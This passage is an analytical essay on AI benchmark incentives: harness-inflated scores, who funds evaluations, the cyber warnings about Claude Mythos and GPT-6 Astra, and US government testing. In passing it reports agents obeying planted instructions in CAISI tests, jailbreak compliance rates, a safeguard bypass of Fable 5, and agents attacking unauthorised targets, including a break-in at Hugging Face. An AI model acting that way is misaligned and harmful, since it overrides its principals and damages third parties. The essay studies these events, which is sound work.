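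OpenAI gave only the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph and explained the change of harness in a footnote. In the results table, it listed that score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both measured with the standard harness. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", according to TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

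The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without a caveat. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The comparison with Opus 5 is less informative, because TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

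Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI had made a reasonable case for its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness makes a model relearn each game at every move. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. These settings are a legitimate form of elicitation, and any developer can turn them on.

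The same argument counts against the table in the launch post. If the standard harness understates what OpenAI's models can do, then Sol's score of 7.8% is too low, and readers should not compare it with Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI already had a fairer figure for Sol, although it came from the public games, not the semi-private set used for Astra's score.

OpenAI also reports the best score from any effort level, which is a milder form of choosing the best of several attempts. The draft it sent to journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, but the published version gave the slightly higher score from high effort.

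Other figures changed after the post was published. Using archived copies, Forlini found that Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and then returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's reported FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% and was 83% the next day, before OpenAI restored the original figure. Some changes made Astra look worse by comparison. Sol's reported score on a test with recent software flaws temporarily doubled, and two Anthropic models' scores rose on a medical benchmark.

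This looks more like haste than a plan to favour Astra. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions to get better scores. They also complained that the system card omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. A change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance if there were 100 questions, but would need another explanation if there were 5,000.

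### Who pays for capability benchmarks

Developers also help fund the tests they compete on. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, created FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Epoch AI disclosed the funding only then.

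Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could test o3 and other models independently. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Meyer reports no evidence that it did. The December disclosure had mentioned OpenAI's funding but not its ownership of the problems or its access to the solutions.

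Epoch AI's ability to measure capabilities, however, depends more on donations than on commercial money. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all paid it for projects, but Epoch AI's *Funders* describes donations as its main support. The largest is a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026, though much of that will pay for research other than benchmarks. Still, a donor with no model to sell evidently thinks tracking AI capabilities is worth a lot of money, as we would expect if the priority explanation is right.

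LMArena began as a grant-funded research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and raised $100 million from investors in May 2025. It started selling evaluations that September, and within four months they were generating annualised revenue of $30 million, according to Bridge Middle East. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts annualised revenue at $100 million by late June.

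Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that LMArena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. LMArena therefore ranks companies that pay it, which gives it a reason to keep large developers happy when it sets rules on private testing. This does not show that payment buys a better rank, and customers would have little reason to pay for a ranking that nobody trusted.

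### The coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

In 2026 OpenAI twice discredited a benchmark on which its models did well. A company that used capability scores only for advertising would likely be reluctant to do this.

The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI selected and published in 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where it would help measure how well models could work on their own. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

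OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, most often tests that required a particular way of writing the code and so rejected other correct solutions. OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

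OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

Neither benchmark was much use for advertising any more. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% in six months. The audit helps explain the slowdown. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI considered only about 70% of the tasks sound, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones.

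Saturation explains the timing of OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified audit better than scientific care does. OpenAI says it began asking about the remaining failures because progress on the benchmark had slowed, and it audited problems that a model often failed, not those it passed. A company motivated only by scientific care might have looked for faults while scores were still rising quickly.

But saturation doesn't explain the quality of the work, since OpenAI could have dropped the benchmarks without comment. Instead it paid engineers to review them, published evidence that its own model had memorised answers, and retracted advice it had given five months earlier. Epoch AI's own review supports the first decision, and its *SWE-bench Verified* is now labelled "Flawed". OpenAI also had a safety reason to care, because it uses coding scores in decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

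OpenAI continued capability testing after these withdrawals. After the first, it reported results on SWE-bench Pro, and after the second, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers. When it launched Astra, it included six other coding scores in the table.

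## Warnings that also advertise: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating

Developers publicise some capability results as warnings. A warning that a model can break into well-protected software is also evidence that it reads and writes code extremely well, and businesses pay for that skill.

Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that this double meaning affects which tests people run. Frightening findings about a new model's abilities spread well in the press and on social media, so testing organisations have a reason to look for them. Developers also benefit, because a model that poses a cyber risk must have strong cyber skills, and signs that a model can plan and scheme support a company's claim to be close to AGI. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give testers and the results they feature in system cards.

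Propensity results are harder to publicise because they come in degrees. Leicht thinks the press distinguishes at most three levels: a model "could" do something if the rate is above 0%, "can" above 10% and "will" above 90%. A rate of 1% therefore makes nearly as good a headline as 50%. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra attacked outside targets far less often once the instructions clearly ruled them out. That difference matters a great deal to anyone using the model, but either rate would support the headline that Astra attacks other people's software.

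Leicht offers no data on press coverage or sales. His example of scheming also complicates the argument, because a tendency to scheme is a propensity. A dramatic enough propensity result can apparently make a developer look advanced too, so the bias he describes may favour dramatic results of any kind as much as it favours capability results.

Leicht also warns about alarming results that have no consequences. If a model is seriously dangerous, its release is a scandal and evaluators should say so. If the results only indicate where the technology is heading, the alarm is exaggerated and people will discount later warnings that deserve attention. His example is OpenAI's o1. He thinks current models are not seriously dangerous, and he imagines opponents of regulation pointing out that evaluators had worried about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway and that nothing terrible happened. He wants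 test results to come with a recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and a statement of whether they concern this model or the general trend.

The warnings about Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are useful tests of his argument because both had consequences.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. The company's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One experiment used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

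Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's web page for the restricted-access programme, presented the model as the company's best yet for coding and described its strength in security as a direct result. The warning and the sales pitch therefore relied on the same ability, as we would expect from Leicht's argument.

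Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price of $25 per million input tokens (units of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also published a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was Anthropic's first system card for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

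Outsiders could check little of this when Anthropic announced it. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so the company withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its descriptions of some of the flaws and exploits. Anthropic promised to release each description within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the description in April, which makes it hard to invent a discovery later.

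The claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws was also partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. But Anthropic chose the bugs it considered most severe for human review, so the remaining reports may contain more errors.

AISI, which has no model to sell, provided an early independent check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once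 it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Was the announcement hype?

Some security specialists were unimpressed. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools. It had found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE said some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code.

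Other sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Leicht had expected people to make a very similar argument about o1. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), explains that many of these comparisons used either an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

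AISI's first result came from an earlier version of Mythos too. In AISI's later tests, a newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no previous model had completed, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos. With so few attempts, two equally good models would often differ by three successes, so this test alone cannot establish which is better.

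Epoch AI built an index from about 15 benchmarks, most of which test a model's ability to write exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI has done paid work for Anthropic, but it lists its data source for each benchmark, so others can check much of the calculation.

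The evidence for Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is weaker. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access has the same limitation, because the firms with access also received the credits.

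Several Glasswing partners praised the model. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said AI models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was referring to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models. These companies' reports are informative because they had seen the model work on their own software, but they had also received privileged access, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

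Overall, Anthropic was right about exploits and may have overstated the advance in finding flaws. A later Anthropic publication, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), says that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was Anthropic's main concern and one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

### The export controls of June 2026

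On June 9, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic launched two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that the company had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic said it had built much stronger ones, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

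On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Amazon triggered the order by reporting that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon alerted officials on the night of June 11 and that at least five other companies called.

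In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After further tests, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem.

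If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon had not revealed any ability unique to Fable 5. But officials were also concerned about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. One told Axios that they did not see other companies' models as national security threats because those models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic itself had publicised that bar in April, so its warning probably contributed to the order.

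Politics may have contributed too, since Anthropic and the Trump administration had long been in conflict over how its models could be used. But that conflict would not explain why the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, as reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Officials had also reacted to Mythos before the controls. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes how such models had disrupted the administration's hands-off approach to AI, and an executive order on model testing came ten days before the controls.

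The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models, so that officials could run their own capability evaluations and test the safeguards. The warning about Mythos thus helped create demand for more capability testing.

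The commercial risk continued after the export controls ended. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it listed a return of the controls among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI publicised Astra's strengths before its dangers. At the start of August, it announced that the unreleased model had solved 10 long-standing mathematics problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). It first disclosed a possible cyber danger later that week, on August 7, through an Axios exclusive, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

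OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. The claim was convenient for publicity because later tests showing that Astra was below Critical would not have made it false. But it also immediately constrained OpenAI's own work. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

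On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored work.

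The cyber warning caused only part of this slowdown. OpenAI gave the break-in at Hugging Face as another cause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause specifically to that incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also deactivated an unreleased model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI would have needed to respond to such an embarrassing break-in even if Astra had been no better at hacking than its predecessor.

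OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1. The company cited benchmark results and tests in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control. AISI's later test on a hardened network gives the rating some outside support, although no security staff were defending that network either.

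At release, OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and then to defenders approved through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a version with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI expected to interrupt some legitimate work. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release but gave no original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

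The Critical rating also led OpenAI to look beyond capability. It concluded that it had to guard against the model acting without permission as well as against malicious users, and it presented its planted-target test as evidence on whether the model would act without permission. The priority explanation recommends this order, in which a finding about what a model can do gives a reason to test what it tends to do. OpenAI had also published the first version of its framework in December 2023, long before any of its models approached this level, so the rule was not invented just to justify Astra's launch. But OpenAI applied the rule to itself, and it judged the safeguards sufficient just 25 days after its first warning.

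### Publicity, cost and truth

Anthropic kept its best model from most customers for two months, and OpenAI interrupted work on Astra and limited some of its most valuable functions. These restrictions are evidence that the companies took the danger seriously, because a company that wanted only publicity would prefer a warning that didn't disrupt its business. But they don't rule out a commercial motive, since restricting a product can also benefit the company. Glasswing introduced Mythos Preview to some of the world's largest software companies while making it look too powerful to sell openly.

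The export controls are poor evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because the company did not choose them and may not have foreseen them in April. They are more useful for judging OpenAI. By August, OpenAI knew that the government had shut down a rival's models and had asked for limits on its own GPT-5.6, yet it announced that Astra might be more dangerous than any model it had released. That could show unusual candour, but it could also be prudence, since officials might have reacted more harshly if they had learned of Astra's abilities from someone else.

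Uncertainty about motive does not prevent us from judging whether the warnings were true. Suppose that a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and that the company would make it whether or not it was true. The announcement then tells the reader nothing, and the probability stays at 30%. It does not fall just because the company profits. Now suppose that an independent tester confirms the claim with a test that 90% of true claims and 10% of false claims would pass. The probability becomes

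(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

These numbers are invented, but they show why AISI's tests matter more than the tone of Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits, and Anthropic gained prestige by saying so.

A company can have commercial reasons to look for and publicise a warning even when the warning is true. Hacking ability is both dangerous and valuable, so the pressure explanation and the priority explanation both predict that developers will test for it. To tell the explanations apart, we need findings that matter for safety but make the product less attractive.

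## The US testing centre: national security and competition with China

A government testing centre has no model to sell, but a government can have political reasons to prefer some results. The US government wants protection from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

### From a safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, according to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing charter. The administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute already gave capabilities a lot of attention. In late 2024, it published joint tests with its UK counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests mostly measured the models' skill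 in biology, hacking and software development.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement gave CAISI these main tasks:

- Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
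- Compare the capabilities of US and "adversary" systems, and follow the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
- Look for security weaknesses, foreign influence, backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems.
- Help industry develop voluntary standards, and guard against foreign regulation that burdens US technology.

The list says CAISI should measure what domestic and foreign systems can do, but it mentions covert malicious behaviour only for adversaries' systems. An earlier paragraph of the statement commits CAISI to identifying vulnerabilities in both US and foreign systems, so the mandate leaves some room for testing how American models behave. The mandate does not mention discrimination, privacy, mental health or jobs.

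People disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The task list partly supports MacKenzie, because CAISI kept testing whether models could help people with hacking and weapons. It supports Carvao on the purpose of the tests, because it includes reporting on who is winning international competition, which a safety institute has no obvious need to do.

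The word "demonstrable" is the closest the statement comes to giving a reason for putting some risks first. The priority explanation predicts a written rationale, but this one is thin. Lutnick did not explain why an AI-assisted chemical attack, which had not happened, was more demonstrable than discrimination by software already in use. A better argument would have been that a chemical attack could kill far more people.

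In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework had not specifically mentioned misinformation, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

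The plan therefore asked NIST to stop referring to misinformation in general, while asking CAISI to look for the Chinese government's misinformation in Chinese models. It also cut the guide's coverage of the environment, one of the societal impacts that companies were already reporting less often. The pressure explanation predicts this sort of change, where a new government alters what is tested without new evidence about the harms.

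The plan also recommended working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, CAISI does not have the power to issue regulations, but its results could prompt action by regulators that do.

### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models

CAISI published its first large comparison on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The centre used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that it built privately with universities and federal agencies. The table groups the main results by type of evaluation.

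| What CAISI measured | Result | Kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 | Capability |
| Obedience to malicious instructions planted in an agent's task | R1-0528 agents were 12 times as likely to obey as agents based on US frontier models | Propensity |
| Answers to openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528 answered 94%, US models 8% | Propensity |
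| Repetition of inaccurate or misleading Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as US models | Propensity |
| Downloads of DeepSeek models | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | Adoption |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. In the hijacking test, the user gives an AI agent an ordinary job, and the agent then comes across text containing instructions to do something else. Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Both tests measure how a model behaves when somebody pushes it towards harm, so they don't show how often it would do harm unprompted. They are still much closer to propensity evaluation than to a test of skill, because any of these models could have written a phishing email if its user had asked for one.

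CAISI also compared costs and found that GPT-5 mini performed similarly to DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This helps buyers but has little to do with national security.

The behavioural differences are large enough to hold up despite some doubts about method. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines rather than using the company's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI presumably reached them through their makers, whose systems may have added filters. Those filters could account for some of the gap between 94% and 8%. But a developer who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets no such filters, so the comparison is fair for that user. The figure of "12 times" is harder to interpret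 without the underlying rates, because it could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

CAISI's test of political narratives was narrower. It asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and the pattern held in both English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. This is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese government's line. It doesn't show whether American models repeat American official claims, because CAISI had no matching questions about the United States.

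Lutnick used the results to promote American products, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). The government had chosen the target and the political questions before CAISI ran any tests. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a business choosing a model for an agent that handles passwords would want to know about the hijacking results.

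### Whose behaviour the government wants measured

The Trump administration asked for propensity findings, funded them and had a cabinet secretary announce them, so it does not avoid findings simply because they concern propensity.

Most of the evidence suggests that the administration avoids only findings about American products. CAISI did publish one propensity result for US models in the DeepSeek report, the 8% jailbreak rate, but it compared favourably with DeepSeek's. The administration does, however, care about some tendencies of domestic models. The Action Plan said the government should buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", a rule that a buyer can't apply without some judgement of how a model behaves. Similarly, a presidential memorandum on national-security uses of AI, issued in June 2026, requires that the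 systems agencies adopt be reliable, steerable and controllable.

The administration therefore asks about a model's behaviour when it judges a rival's product, when it buys AI for its own use and when it has a political grievance about that behaviour. None of this has led to a published test of whether American models deceive users or exceed their instructions.

Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission. American companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and they might stop if CAISI published embarrassing results. But this can't explain all of the difference, because CAISI had tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 after their release and could have reported on their behaviour in the same detail.

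CAISI's later reports on Chinese models devoted more space to capability and to competition between the US and China. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it estimated that the best US models led the best Chinese ones by about 8 months. According to NIST, CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

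Estimating in months how far Chinese models lag American ones helps the US government judge whether it is winning, and can also help with safety. If, in about 8 months, Chinese developers will release the weights of a model as good at hacking as today's best American one, defenders have about that long to fix the flaws it could exploit. CAISI's mandate includes both purposes.

### The agreements of May 2026

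CAISI tested many more American models than it wrote about. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It also reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

Developers frequently supplied versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is good practice in a capability evaluation, but tests of these versions can't measure how the product will behave for ordinary users. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings and let experts from across the government take part. NIST said the agreements' aims included voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

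Such an agreement can improve a model without giving the public any information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Still, as in the payoff example at the start, a company that expects confidentiality may agree to tests it would otherwise avoid.

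### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. He had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the following procedure:

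1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
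4. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
5. Developers and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

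The designation depends only on skill at hacking. A model with modest hacking skill and a strong tendency to exceed its instructions would fall outside the scheme. So would a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking, even though biosecurity was on CAISI's list of demonstrable risks. The order came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and its narrow focus matches what had worried officials that spring.

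The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety (work such as aligning models with human values) to AI security (protection from threats such as cyberattacks). It also notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define "covered" too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. In July, OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face during a test, which showed a failure of behaviour as much as hacking skill. If the framework took this into account, we would expect it to test whether models attack targets that nobody authorised. Officials described only tests of hacking capability, but the framework is confidential,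 so outsiders can't rule out that it covers more.

That confidentiality extends to the results. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. Protect Democracy sued for it and received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

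Marcus also describes the framework as secret regulation that decides which models companies can release. This contradicts the order's text, under which a developer can ignore the process. But ten days after the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, so a company might reasonably worry that refusing would have consequences.

### The halt to public reports

In the week after the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times. They also had it take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

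The report describes a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials thought the order had created a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, and some saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more influence over testing. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever did it.

OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to get more money and responsibilities, which a company that simply wanted less scrutiny would not do. But OpenAI had worked with the centre since the Biden administration and may have preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could judge a model risky and delay it.

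CAISI published one more evaluation that summer, of the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On July 23, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table compares Kimi K3 with the US models that were best at hacking and with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

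| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, turned into full control | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the figures for GLM-5.2's browser attacks. As before, nobody was defending the network in the network attack test. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in 10 attempts, while the most capable models had managed it 6 or 7 times in earlier tests.

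The two institutes also placed models on a scale of overall hacking ability, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based on a single benchmark.

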